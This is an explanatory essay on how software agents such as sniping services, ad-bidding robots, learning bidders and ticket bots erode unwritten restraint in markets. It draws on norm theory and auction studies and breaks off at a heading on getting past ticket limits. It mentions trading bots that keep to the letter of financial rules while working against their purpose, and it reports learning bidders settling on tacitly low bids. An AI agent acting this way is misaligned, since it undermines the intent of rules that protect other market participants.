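# How strategic software agents erode informal conventions in markets built for humans

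## What unwritten restraint does in a market and what keeps people to it

A convention of restraint is an unwritten, shared expectation that people in a market will not make a profitable move that its formal rules allow. A bakery queue depends on one. The third person in line could buy the whole tray of loaves and resell them to the people behind at double the price. No shop rule forbids this, but hardly anyone does it, so the baker can manage without numbered tickets or a limit per customer.

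Larger markets have relied on similar restraint, and software has made it harder to sustain. An agent, meaning software that chooses and carries out actions in a market for a person or firm (its principal), can bid in the last second of an online auction, buy up the tickets in a sale before the public reaches the front of the queue, or trade on a quoted stock price before the trader who posted it has time to update it. Language-model agents, whose choices come from a large language model, can also bargain in ordinary language. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Full-Stack Alignment* of trading bots that keep to the wording of financial rules while working against their purpose. Whether a convention survives such agents depends on why people held back before the agents came, which is harder to establish than it looks.

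### Conventions and norms

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of convention in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes a Lewis convention as a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation. Everyone conforms and expects the others to conform. People rank the possible outcomes in roughly the same way, and each wants everyone to conform so long as nearly everyone does. Some other regularity would also have worked if the group had settled on it. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right is the usual example. The convention is largely self-enforcing because a driver who switches to the left gains nothing and risks a collision.

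The bakery queue doesn't fit this account, because whoever buys up the tray gains by it, and gains most when everyone else behaves well. Bicchieri's account of social norms comes closer. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) defines a social norm by two beliefs and a preference. People believe that enough others in their group conform (an empirical expectation), and that enough others think they ought to conform and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). They prefer to conform on condition that they hold both beliefs. A convention, in her sense, needs only the first belief and the conditional preference. By her definitions, a convention of restraint is therefore a social norm. The name "convention" follows everyday speech, in which people call the unwritten rules of a trade its conventions.

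The word "conditional" matters most here. Someone who would never resell the bread, whatever the rest of the queue did, is following what Bicchieri calls a moral norm. Most restraint in markets probably depends more on what other people do. People readily accept "nobody else pays" as an excuse for unpaid dues, but "everyone else is cruel" is a poor excuse for cruelty.

Bicchieri makes the same point with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Without a norm, the only stable outcome is that both cheat. A norm changes the payoffs because a cheat now expects punishment, so cooperating becomes the best reply to someone who cooperates. But mutual cheating remains stable too. A market can therefore move between cooperation and cheating when people's expectations of each other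 change, even if their characters do not.

The main benefit of restraint in a market is that traders can take fewer precautions. The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed American manufacturers about their contracts. His *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963) reported that a firm which insisted on planning for every remote contingency caused delay, sometimes lost the sale, and signalled distrust. In the New York diamond trade, sellers often hand over stones and wait thirty or sixty days for payment, roughly the time it takes to cut a stone. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes this as an implicit loan market, and many of the dealers it finances cannot easily borrow elsewhere. Not every such norm is good for the public. Bicchieri points out that some norms help one group shut out another and keep valuable resources to itself.

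### Unwilling or unable

People hold back from a profitable move either because they are unwilling to make it, though they could (restraint by choice), or because they are too slow or too busy (restraint by incapacity).

Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms about topics including what happens when a buyer cancels an order. By law, the buyer owed the seller its expenses so far plus its lost profit. Yet all ten purchasing agents he asked expected to cancel freely, paying only for major costs such as scrapped steel, and all 17 sales staff said they often had to accept this. The sellers knew about the cancellations and chose not to press their claims.

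Buyers sent orders on their own forms, sellers accepted on theirs, and the fine print on the backs often conflicted. Macaulay describes a clerk who checks 100 to 500 of these forms a day and reads only the fronts, because he has neither the time nor the training for the rest. One large maker of packaging audited its orders for sample days in four years. It had failed to agree terms, or to form a binding contract at all, on 75% of the orders in 1953 and on 59.5% in 1956, the best of the four years. Without a contract, a customer could perhaps have walked away and left the firm with boxes printed in the customer's own design, which nobody else could use. The audit doesn't show how many customers held back out of decency and how many had never read the back of the form.

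As long as breaking a convention takes a lot of work, an outside observer cannot tell whether people in a market hold back by choice or because they are unable to break it. Years of good behaviour are therefore weak evidence of goodwill if bad behaviour would have taken a clerk all night.

### What holds people back

A support is anything that keeps people to a convention, such as effort, slowness, the chance of being recognised, retaliation by others, or conscience. The best evidence on the last three comes from trades that settle most of their disputes without courts.

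The diamond dealers Bernstein studied have an almost pure convention of restraint. A buyer who makes an offer seals the stone in an envelope, writes the terms on it and signs across the seal. The offer binds the buyer until one o'clock the next day, and the seller is not supposed to show the stone to anyone else before then. If someone who saw the stone earlier offers more, the trade rules allow the seller to call the first buyer and end the arrangement. By custom, though, the seller also tells the first buyer about the new offer and lets him match it.

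According to Bernstein, dealers keep to such customs mainly because of what she calls a reputation bond, which is the future profit a dealer would lose by breaking his word, minus whatever he could make up elsewhere. The New York club, which had 2,000 members when she wrote, makes that bond larger. If a member ignores an arbitration award for ten working days, the club posts his photograph in its rooms and informs the other exchanges in a worldwide federation of twenty. Bernstein also includes guilt and lost self-esteem among the reasons dealers comply, though she thought these were becoming less important in the trade.

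The dealers did not rely on reputation alone. A broker who received an offer of $500 a carat could report $400 to the seller and pocket the difference, and the seller would struggle to find out. A buyer who regretted an offer could stop answering the phone until it lapsed. To guard against these breaches, the dealers wrote the terms on the sealed envelope and had a club director certify the time of acceptance. They added formalities where a breach was hard to detect, which is what one would expect if the unwritten rules depended largely on people recognizing a breach.

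Mild punishment can be effective. Bernstein later studied cotton merchants, whose private system of rules and arbitration had lasted since the mid-1800s. When one of them misbehaves, the others may refuse to deal with the offender for a set period or spread "a little negative gossip", and then go back to cooperating. Robert Ellickson found that cattle ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, settled damage by stray animals through give-and-take, gossip and occasional retaliation, with little regard to who was legally liable. Elinor Ostrom studied shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that had lasted for generations, and found users who watched each other and penalised a first offence lightly.

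The manufacturers Macaulay studied are a similar case. Their salesmen and purchasing agents had often dealt with each other for five to 25 years, and some buyers sent their suppliers graded report cards. One purchasing agent said that you don't quote contract clauses at people "if you ever want to do business again."

It is unclear how far this evidence generalizes. Macaulay warned of sampling bias, since nearly all his companies had plants in Wisconsin and 17 of them made machinery. When a later critic objected to the lack of a proper sample and statistics, Macaulay replied that many others had found similar patterns in very different places (reproduced in Indisputably's *Stone Soup Mini-Course*). In a small set of more recent interviews, Bozovic and Hadfield found firms that relied on informal enforcement but also tailored their contracts, consulted them when problems arose and paid for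 legal advice. Richman (2017) reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that trust among diamond merchants has since eroded, and with it their confidence in the industry's arbitration.

The larger limitation is that people in most of these settings know each other or can easily find out about each other. The settings show that recognition and retaliation can sustain restraint, but they give much less reason to expect it among strangers.

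### A condition for holding back

The supports can be put into one rough inequality. It is a simplification for the purpose of illustration and comes from none of these studies. A person holds back when

g < e + pL + s

Here g is the gain from the breach, and e is the effort it takes, including time. The chance that others recognise the breaker is p, and L is the loss their response would then cause. The discomfort of doing it is s. To use an example with invented numbers, suppose a breach would bring in 20, and compare a person with a program that does the same thing for a principal who never meets the other side.

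| | Person | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (e) | 12 | 0.1 |
| Recognition times loss (pL) | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 |
| Discomfort (s) | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 2.6 |
| Gain (g) | 20 | 20 |
| Outcome | holds back | breaches |

If only the effort falls, the person's total drops to 14.1, below the gain of 20, and the convention fails. If only the chance of recognition falls, the total is 18.5 and the convention fails again. If only the discomfort falls, the total is 22 and the person still holds back. Other numbers would give other results, but in this example conscience and fear of retaliation together come to only 14, so effort was also needed to bring the total above the gain.

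Software also makes small breaches worth committing. The person in the table ignores any gain below 26, while the program takes any gain above 2.6. Once a breach takes almost no effort, restoring restraint requires a large expected penalty. With e at 0.1 and s at 1, the expected penalty pL must exceed 18.9, which means either a chance of recognition above 63% at the old loss of 30 or a loss above 378 at the new chance of 5%.

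Bicchieri has two objections to reasoning of this kind. The first is that people seldom calculate. They follow a familiar norm by default, often without thinking of any sanction, until conforming becomes too burdensome. This fairly describes how most people behave in queues, and it suggests that human restraint rests partly on habit, which the inequality leaves out. An ordinary bidding program has no such habit unless somebody writes one into it. Her second objection, which she considers more important, is that a cost-benefit model ignores how other people's behavior affects the choice. That behavior affects both L and s, because others punish a breach only while they still care about the convention, and few people feel bad about doing what everybody does.

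### Meeting again

Part of L is lost future business, and a standard model of repeated dealing shows how likely future dealings must be to keep traders from breaching. Two traders deal with each other over repeated rounds. In each round, a trader who breaches while the other holds back gets T = 5, and the one who holds back gets the lowest payoff. If both hold back, each gets R = 3; if both breach, each gets P = 1. Let d be the chance of another round, and suppose each trader holds back until the other breaches, then breaches in every later round.

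Holding back for good is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A breach brings T once and P in every later round, or T + dP/(1 − d). Restraint pays if

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d)

Multiplying through by 1 − d gives R ≥ T − d(T − P), and hence

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If the chance of another round is 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and a breach 14. If the chance is 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and a breach about 5.4, so a self-interested trader cheats. A milder punishment than permanent breakdown costs the breaker less and so needs a higher d. Bernstein applies a related model by the economist Robert Sugden to the diamond trade, where the chance of meeting again is high. (Her article prints the critical ratio upside down: the chance of another round has to exceed the cost of restraint divided by the benefit of the other side's restraint.)

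In a big market the same two traders may never meet again, so restraint depends on whether the next partner knows what happened with the last one. Let q be the chance that a partner recognises a past breaker, and assume that an unrecognised breaker collects 5 again. The condition becomes dq ≥ 0.5. A trader who is 90% sure of another deal but recognisable only half the time has a dq of 0.45, just below the threshold. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Law Merchant by Milgrom, North, and Weingast* describes this as the problem of scaling up, in which each merchant knows only his own dealings and the strategies that sustain cooperation fail without information about everyone else's. Shared records, such as the diamond club's posted photographs, raise q and can restore cooperation even among merchants who never meet twice. An agent that can open a new account for every purchase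 lowers q, because partners can't connect it to its past breaches.

### How a few breakers can end a convention

Bicchieri notes that people conform only when they believe enough others are conforming, and that how many is enough varies from person to person. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter built a model on such differences. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. In his best-known illustration, a crowd of a hundred has thresholds running from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, and so on until everyone is rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with a single rioter, although the two crowds are nearly identical.

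The same arithmetic applies to a market of 100 people who keep a convention of restraint. Suppose that ten of them would abandon it after seeing three others break it, twenty after seeing ten, thirty after seeing thirty, and 37 after seeing sixty. The remaining three acquire and use software that makes breaking the convention nearly effortless. Their three breaches lead the first ten to join them, making 13. The next twenty then join (33), then the thirty (63), and then everyone else. If only two people had acquired the software, the other 98 would have kept to the convention. With three, the spread would have stopped at 13 if the group of twenty had needed to see fifteen people break it.

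Whether a convention lasts depends less on the average trader's decency than on the few people with the lowest thresholds for breaking it and on how visible their breaches are. Some conventions are also weaker than they appear, because people may follow a norm that most of them privately dislike, each thinking that the others approve of it. Bicchieri calls this pluralistic ignorance. She adds that learning what others really think may not be enough to end such a norm, since people must also be confident that nobody will punish them for dropping it.

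A convention is harder to restore than to break. If the market's owner bans the three programs after the collapse, 97 people are still breaking the convention. Each of them sees 96 others doing so, far more than the sixty it took for even the most patient group to start breaking it, so nobody in the example has a reason to be the first to return to it.

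## Software bidders in online auctions

By 2000, eBay users could buy programs that placed a bid in the last seconds of an auction. Bidders call this sniping, and eBay had already posted a notice that it would not accept complaints about the practice. Over the next few years, advertisers who bid for space beside search results began using robots that constantly changed their bids, day and night. In both markets the software did what a very patient person could have done by hand. It saved eBay buyers a few cents per item, but in search advertising it made prices so unstable that the search engines changed the auction.

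### Why anyone bids late

An eBay bidder enters the most he would pay, and the site bids for him, which is called proxy bidding. The price stays one small increment above the second-highest maximum. If Ann enters $80, Bob enters $70 and the increment is $1, Ann wins and pays $71. She would still pay $71 if she had entered $75 or $500, so she gains nothing by understating what the item is worth to her. Economists call this a second-price auction.

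Under such a rule, Ann might as well enter $80 on the first day and forget about it. eBay gave bidders this advice in 1999, according to *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002). It explained that a bidder who loses at the last minute has only lost to somebody willing to pay more.

The advice assumes that everyone else follows it. Suppose Bob would pay up to $70 but enters only the opening bid of $20, planning to raise it whenever somebody outbids him. If Ann, who values the item at $80, bids that amount on the first day, Bob raises his bid to $70 and she pays $71, a gain of $9. If she waits until the last seconds, Bob has no time to respond and she pays $21, a gain of $59. Even if her late bid has only a one-in-five chance of arriving, she gains $11.80 on average by waiting, more than by bidding early. Waiting would be better even if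 she valued the item at only $60, because Bob would outbid her if she bid early. If her late bid arrived, she would win the item even though Bob values it more.

If Bob had entered his full $70 at the start, Ann would have gained nothing by waiting and would have risked losing her bid. The best time to bid therefore depends on the opponent. *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions* (Ockenfels and Roth, 2006) proves that no strategy in an eBay auction is best against every opponent.

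Experts have their own reason to bid late. When a well-known antiques dealer bids on a vase, other bidders learn that it is probably genuine. One collector told Roth and Ockenfels that an expert who bids early has "authenticated the item for free".

Late bidding can be profitable even when every bidder is sophisticated, because some late bids get lost. Suppose two collectors would each pay $60 for a lamp that opens at $20, and one late bid in five fails to arrive. If they bid against each other early, the price goes to about $60 and neither gains. If both wait, each has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of being the only one whose bid gets through, and then pays $20. Waiting is therefore worth an expected $6.40 to each, while the seller's expected revenue falls from $60 to about $45. Roth and Ockenfels call this a kind of implicit collusion against the seller. Sniping here is a form of restraint,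 since each bidder holds back an early bid for fear of starting a bidding war.

### Hard close and soft close

eBay auctions end at a fixed time, which is called a hard close. Amazon also ran auctions at the time, under similar rules except that it used a soft close: any bid in the last ten minutes extended the auction until ten minutes had passed without another. An attentive rival could therefore always answer a late bid.

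Roth and Ockenfels collected 480 auctions that ended between October 1999 and January 2000, with 2,279 bidders. Each site supplied half the auctions, split equally between computers and antiques. The table shows how many auctions received their final bid within a given time of the deadline. For Amazon, the deadline is the one that would have applied without the late bid.

| Final bid within | eBay (of 240) | Amazon (of 240) |
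|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 163 | 54 |
| 10 minutes | 132 | 28 |
| 1 minute | 89 | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 29 | 0 |

More experienced bidders, measured by feedback from past transactions, bid later on eBay but earlier on Amazon, though the Amazon effect was only weakly significant. eBay bidders also bid later on antiques, where expertise matters, than on computers, and Amazon bidders didn't. People chose which site to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but a difference in the type of customer would not easily explain why experience had opposite effects on the two sites.

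They also sent a questionnaire to 368 people who had bid in the last minute of an eBay auction, and a fifth replied. Of those, 91% said they typically planned from the start to bid late, and most said they wanted to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down. About 10%, mostly experienced antiques buyers, said they were protecting information. Fewer than 10%, mostly beginners, seemed not to know about proxy bidding. The respondents had all sniped successfully and cared enough to answer, so their replies are better evidence of why people snipe than of how common sniping is.

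More than 90% of the respondents had never used sniping software. They opened several browser windows, set their computer clocks to eBay time and waited. Sniping was therefore common before most snipers used software for it.

Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) ran laboratory auctions to isolate the effect of the ending rule, in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*. They told each participant how much the item was worth to them, between $6 and $10, and paid the winner that value minus the price. Two people bid against each other in an early stage until neither wanted to raise, and then each could place one late bid. The auction then ended under the hard close, but under the soft close a late bid that got through reopened the early stage. Late bids got through 80% of the time, except in a second version of the hard close, where they always got through.

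In the first auctions, about 40% of bidders bid late under every rule. By the eighteenth auction, about 10% did so under the soft close, 50% under the hard close when late bids could be lost, and 80% under the hard close when every bid arrived. The ending rule alone was enough to reproduce the difference between the two sites. The 80% figure is evidence against implicit collusion as the main motive, because two bidders who both wait gain nothing by it if every bid arrives, so most of the snipers were probably taking advantage of people like Bob.

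The soft close raised slightly more revenue than the other formats and gave the item to the bidder who valued it more slightly more often. Much of the inefficiency under the hard close came from lost bids. Among experienced bidders, the higher-value bidder won 98% of the time when late bids always arrived and 88% when a fifth of them were lost. Ariely and colleagues warn against applying these figures directly to internet auctions, which often have more than two bidders and a lower risk of losing a bid.

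### What sniping services changed

A customer gives a sniping service an item and a maximum bid, and the service bids seconds before the close, so the customer doesn't have to wait and time the bid. Roth and Ockenfels's respondents typically estimated a 10% chance that a planned late bid would arrive too late, and another 10% chance that something else would keep them from the computer. One service, eSnipe, reported that 4.5% of its bids failed in September 2000. In a 2004 experiment, another service missed only two of 272 bids. If the laboratory results carry over, more reliable software reduced one of the harms of sniping, because fewer items went to the wrong person when a bid was lost.

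Sniping services stayed small at first. *Measuring the Benefits to Sniping on eBay* (Gray and Reiley, 2004) reports that eSnipe had 50,000 registered users when eBay had 65 million. It placed more than 10,000 bids a day and charged only the users who won. *Is Sniping A Problem For Online Auction Markets?* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2015) later found bids in the last ten seconds of over 30% of eBay auctions, compared with 12% in Roth and Ockenfels's much smaller sample. The share of bids that were snipes peaked in the middle of the night, when most people were asleep and the programs were still running.

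Customers of sniping services gained little. For *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets*, Ely and Hossain (2006) bid on new movie DVDs in 566 eBay auctions. They first decided what each film was worth to them, then placed 294 bids on the first day of the auction and had a sniping service place the other 272 in the last five seconds. After adjustment for differences between auctions, sniping raised their average gain by 18 cents, a little over 1% of the average value of $14.05.

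They think an early bid had two effects that nearly cancelled out. It provoked incremental bidders into raising the price, but it also showed other buyers that the auction already had a competitor. Many copies of the same film were on sale, so some of those buyers bid on another copy instead. Six or more rivals turned up in 31% of the auctions they sniped and in only 6% of those where they bid early. These counts can't settle the explanation, because the researchers also show that bidders without such habits could produce a similar pattern. They base their case for it on other results, including how often they won.

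Gray and Reiley bought pairs of identical items from the same sellers, sniping one of each pair and bidding early on the other. In the 59 usable pairs, the sniped item cost 2.54% less on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9.25% less to 4.17% more, so the result is consistent with either no benefit or a useful discount. Ely and Hossain's larger study is the better guide, but it covers only one kind of cheap, standard product. An expert hiding an interest in a rare antique could gain far more by sniping.

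Few people would stay up until two in the morning to gain 18 cents, but the gain may still be worth having if a program does the waiting.

Sniping also drives away some new bidders, a harm that these experiments don't measure. Backus and colleagues followed first-time eBay bidders who were winning with five minutes left and then lost. About 49% of those outbid before the last three seconds never bid again. Among those outbid in the last three seconds, the share was about 3.5 percentage points higher. This comparison could understate the harm, because sniping is more common in auctions with few bidders, and those auctions also give newcomers a better reason to come back. Backus and colleagues therefore also compared bidders in different time zones. At 10 p.m. in San Francisco it is 1 a.m. in New York, so fewer people are awake to bid by hand, and snipers place a larger share of bids than at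 10 p.m. in New York. Using only such differences, they estimated an effect of 18 percentage points. This estimate assumes that San Franciscans and New Yorkers who bid at the same local hour are otherwise alike, which is plausible but hard to check. Even a 3.5-point increase is a real loss for a site that depends on new bidders.

### Is sniping a breach?

eBay permits sniping, and whether it breaks an unwritten norm is disputed. Many users complain about snipers on forums and blogs. Others were trading tips on how to snipe in eBay's own chat rooms when Roth and Ockenfels did their study, and EZ Sniper's *Auction Bidding Research Results*, a page run by a sniping service, quotes the 91% figure from their questionnaire to attract customers. On eBay, neither of the two beliefs behind a social norm in Bicchieri's sense would have been safe.

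Part of the resentment probably comes from treating eBay as a live auction, in which the auctioneer waits for another bid before bringing down the hammer. Amazon named its extension rule "Going, Going, Gone" after that custom. A newcomer who expects the pause will feel cheated when it doesn't come, but a bidder who entered his true maximum loses only if the price exceeds what he was willing to pay. Sniping is therefore a better example of software making a permitted but sometimes resented tactic easy and reliable than of software destroying an agreed convention.

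### How bidding robots made Overture's prices cycle

Search advertising gives a clearer case of harm. In 1997 a company called GoTo, later renamed Overture and bought by Yahoo, began auctioning the ad positions beside search results. Advertisers bid an amount per click for a keyword such as "Hawaii". The highest bidder got the top position, the next got the second, and each paid its own bid for each click. Economists call this a generalized first-price auction. Advertisers could change their bids at any time.

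*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007) gives an example with three advertisers and two positions. The top position gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100. A click is worth $10 to advertiser 1, $4 to advertiser 2 and $2 to advertiser 3. The turning point in step 4 follows from these numbers.

1. Advertiser 3 bids $2.00, and advertiser 2 bids $2.01 to be sure of a position. Advertiser 1 takes the top with $2.02.
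2. Advertiser 2 now makes 100 × ($4 − $2.01) = $199 an hour in second place. At the top, with a bid of $2.03, it would make 200 × ($4 − $2.03) = $394. It bids $2.03.
3. Advertiser 1 answers with $2.04, advertiser 2 with $2.05, and so on, a cent at a time.
4. When advertiser 1 reaches $3.00, advertiser 2 would have to pay $3.01 for the top and would make only 200 × $0.99 = $198. Second place at $2.01 is now better by a dollar, so it drops back to $2.01.
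5. Advertiser 1 is paying 98 cents more per click than it needs to. It cuts its bid to $2.02, and the climb begins again.

The climb takes 99 raises. Two people who each revised their bids once a day would need about seven weeks to complete it, and most would give up before then. Two robots that each revise once a minute need about 50 minutes. Prices had stayed steady because changing a bid was a bother, and advertisers had no other reason to hold back.

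Overture supplied some of the bidding robots itself. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) describes Overture's "autobid" system, which raised an advertiser's bid one cent at a time up to a set maximum and lowered it whenever the same position was available for less. When two of these programs competed for a keyword, their bids rose slowly and dropped suddenly in a sawtooth pattern. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern for most keywords and most periods in a year of bids, from June 2002 to June 2003, in 1,000 of Overture's top markets.

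In the worked example, the search engine's revenue depends heavily on who has a robot. Suppose advertiser 1 has a fast robot and the others can change their bids only once a day. Advertiser 2 can't hold the top position for more than a moment, so it may as well bid $2.01 and stay in second place. Advertiser 1 pays $2.02. Neither price would rise even if a click were worth $100 to both advertisers.

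| Rule and bidders | Revenue per hour | Who is on top |
|---|---|---|
| First price, one fast robot | $605 | Advertiser 1 |
| First price, two robots cycling | about $750 | 1 and 2 in turn |
| Generalized second price, truthful bids | $1,000 | Advertiser 1 |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, truthful bids | $800 | Advertiser 1 |

The last row shows a rule under which each advertiser pays the value that the others lose because it takes part. Without advertiser 1, advertiser 2 would get 100 more clicks worth $4 each and advertiser 3 would get 100 clicks worth $2 each, so advertiser 1 pays $600. Without advertiser 2, advertiser 3 would get clicks worth $200, so advertiser 2 pays $200. Bidding truthfully is an advertiser's best strategy under this rule whatever the others do, so Edelman and Ostrovsky compared Overture's actual revenue with what the rule would have raised.

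Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated that the alternative rule would have raised revenue by about 7%, or 9% with a different weighting, for keywords with at least ten bidders on average. Over all keywords, it would have brought in only about two-thirds of what Overture earned. The claim that cycling cost Overture money therefore depends on the popular keywords. They consider these the relevant group because valuable keywords were attracting more bidders over time.

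The estimates are lower bounds because they use each advertiser's highest bid in a week as the value of a click to that advertiser. In the worked example, advertiser 1 never bids more than $3.00 for clicks worth $10 each. The same method would put revenue under the alternative rule at $699 an hour instead of the true $800, so the cycling would wrongly appear to have raised the search engine's revenue.

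Lower revenue for a search engine means lower costs for advertisers, so it isn't a loss to everyone. But the bidding is wasteful because the advertiser who values the top position most holds it only about half the time, and advertisers spend money on robots whose main job is to beat other robots. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz (2024) note in *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction* that the constant bid changes also strained the company's ad servers.

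### The move to second prices

Google started its own pay-per-click auction in February 2002 with a different payment rule, the generalized second-price rule, which Overture later adopted. Each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one place below, plus a small increment. Google also weights bids by how likely people are to click on the ad. Advertiser 1 can now bid $10 and pay about $4, so using a robot to lower its bid to $4.01 doesn't save it any money.

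The new rule removed the reason for trimming bids, but advertisers still had some reason to watch their rivals. If the second position in the example drew 199 clicks instead of 100, advertiser 1 would make $1,200 an hour at the top and $1,592 in second place, where a click costs $2, so it would do better to bid less than its true value. Yahoo also limited how often bidding software could change a bid, while people could change theirs as often as they liked.

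In March and April 2005, after both companies had switched, Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top ad for ten keywords about every seven minutes. The median time an ad stayed on top was 14 minutes at both Google and Yahoo. On Yahoo, two sites advertising on "mesothelioma" replaced each other at the top all afternoon, while Travelocity held the top spot for "car rent" throughout. On Google's "arthritis" page, one advertiser regained the top spot within minutes each time it lost it, while the other usually took hours. This suggests that a fast robot was competing with a slower one or a person. Edelman and Ostrovsky could not see the bids, so technical causes remain possible, but it is unlikely that the value of a click from an arthritis patient was changing that quickly.

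First-price rules aren't always unstable. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz point out that the old bidding cycle required a bidder to be certain that one more cent would win. Search engines now adjust each bid by a quality score that can vary between users, so an extra cent only slightly raises the chance of winning. In their model, with enough such variation, two advertisers settle on steady bids. If the second position gets 70% as many clicks as the first, the first-price rule then brings in over 60% more revenue than the second-price rule. Google uses second prices for ads on its own search pages and first prices for ads it places on other companies' sites.

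### Bidders that learn

Overture's robots followed fixed instructions. A learning program works out its own bids from experience, and Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, tested what happens when two of them meet. Their bidders used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate Q(b) of how well each possible bid b pays in the long run. The program usually chooses the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. After each auction it updates the estimate for the bid it made:

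new Q(b) = (1 − α) × old Q(b) + α × (r + γ × highest Q)

Here r is the profit from that auction, α (0.05) sets how fast new results replace old ones, and γ (0.99) is the weight on future profit. The program keeps no record of its rival's behavior, so it can't threaten or punish that rival.

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each, in which two bidding programs competed for an item worth 1 to both. The programs could bid in steps of 0.05 up to 0.95. Both ended at 0.95, the fully competitive bid, under the second-price rule, but the average winning bid under the first-price rule was 0.24.

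The reason resembles the bid trimming at Overture. After a first-price bidder outbids its rival by a wide margin, it learns that a bid just above the rival's is more profitable. That lowers bids, and the two programs' bids tend to converge again at a low level. A second-price winner pays the rival's bid, so lowering its own bid wouldn't reduce the price it pays. When Banchio and Skrzypacz also started both programs at a low bid of 0.4, the second-price bidders returned to fully competitive bids, while the first-price bidders stayed low.

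A small change in what the programs could see removed the problem. Suppose both have been bidding 0.3, each winning half the time and making 0.35 per auction on average, and they then move up to 0.4, where each makes 0.30. A program that updates only the bid it has just made still has a high estimate for 0.3, so both soon drift back. If the auctioneer reveals the lowest bid that would have won, each program can work out that 0.3 would have earned nothing against a rival at 0.4. It stops going back, and bids rise to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions to first prices. Economists usually worry that openness helps colluding bidders, who can then spot a cheat. These programs weren't watching for cheats, and for them the information had the opposite effect. (Whether sellers' pricing programs learn to keep prices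 high is a separate question.)

### Matching the rule to the software

A program that bids in the last second can take an item cheaply from an incremental bidder on eBay, whereas on Amazon the same bid would have given that bidder ten more minutes to reply. A robot that lowers its bid to a cent above the next one sets off a cycle of bidding under Overture's old rule but saves its owner nothing under Google's. The Amazon and Google rules reduced the gain from these tactics without slowing the software, so the markets depended less on bidders' restraint.

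Such a remedy works only if the designer knows what software the bidders use. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023, revised 2026), Rawat simulated several kinds of bidding program under first-price and second-price rules. With Q-learning bidders who always valued the item equally, the two rules raised about the same revenue, which casts doubt on how far Banchio and Skrzypacz's large gap generalizes. Second-price auctions raised more with learners that also used information about each auction, while first-price auctions raised more with budget-pacing programs, which spread a fixed budget over many auctions and dominate the large advertising platforms. The number of bidders affected revenue far more than the programs' learning settings did. Low bids caused by learning can look the same in the sales records as low bids caused by a tight budget. A platform that mistook budget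 pacing for collusion and switched to second prices would probably lower its revenue.

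## Ticket bots and the public queue

In an auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. For a concert, the performer or promoter usually sets a price at which far more people want seats than the hall can hold, and sells to whoever arrives first. This was already the practice when Charles Dickens read *A Christmas Carol* in New York in early 1868. Tickets cost $2, sold out in half a day and reportedly fetched as much as $20 afterwards. Bhave and Budish (2017), in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, add that a boy reportedly got $30 in gold for a good place in the line.

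### Why performers charge so little

Part of the reason is that people resent sellers who raise prices when demand is high. In a 1986 study by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. When the researchers asked how a football team should allocate scarce tickets, most people ranked a queue as the fairest method and an auction as the least fair. A band has good reason to avoid looking greedy if it hopes to sell albums, shirts and tickets for next year's tour to the same people.

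Performers also want full houses. The economist Gary Becker suggested that demand for a concert depends partly on other people's demand for it, so a price slightly too high could make sales collapse rather than leave just a few seats empty. And some performers want fans without much money to be able to attend.

Bhave and Budish point out that a performer's reasons for setting a low price don't explain why the performer would want a ticket broker to buy at that price and pocket the difference. A low price benefits fans only if they get the tickets, so sellers usually limit each buyer to a few. The limit is a written rule, but sellers mostly enforce it by counting accounts and payment cards, so it relies on an unwritten expectation that each person buys only once.

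Some people never shared that expectation. In 1999 New York's attorney general described "diggers", groups who pushed and intimidated their way to the front of ticket lines. The effort needed to take many places probably protected the queue more than the expectation did, because a broker who wanted 75 places had to find 75 people to stand in line.

### What a place at the front is worth

Suppose that a ticket costs $100 and resells for $150, of which the resale site keeps $15, and that each buyer may have four. A broker makes $35 on each ticket, or $140 on four. The broker can hire people to wait in line for ten hours at $20 an hour, or open online accounts at $10 each, including the software and a payment card. (All these numbers are invented.)

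| | Hired queuer | Online account |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on four tickets | $140 | $140 |
| Cost of getting them | $200 | $10 |
| Profit | −$60 | $130 |
| Gain per ticket needed to break even | $50 | $2.50 |

The broker gets 300 tickets and makes $9,750 with 75 accounts, but would lose $4,500 by hiring 75 people to queue instead. Some events, like Dickens's readings, are so underpriced that brokers can afford to hire people to queue. Software makes bulk buying worthwhile for ordinary events too, and makes it worthwhile to grab other underpriced things, such as free restaurant reservations.

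### How a broker gets past the limit

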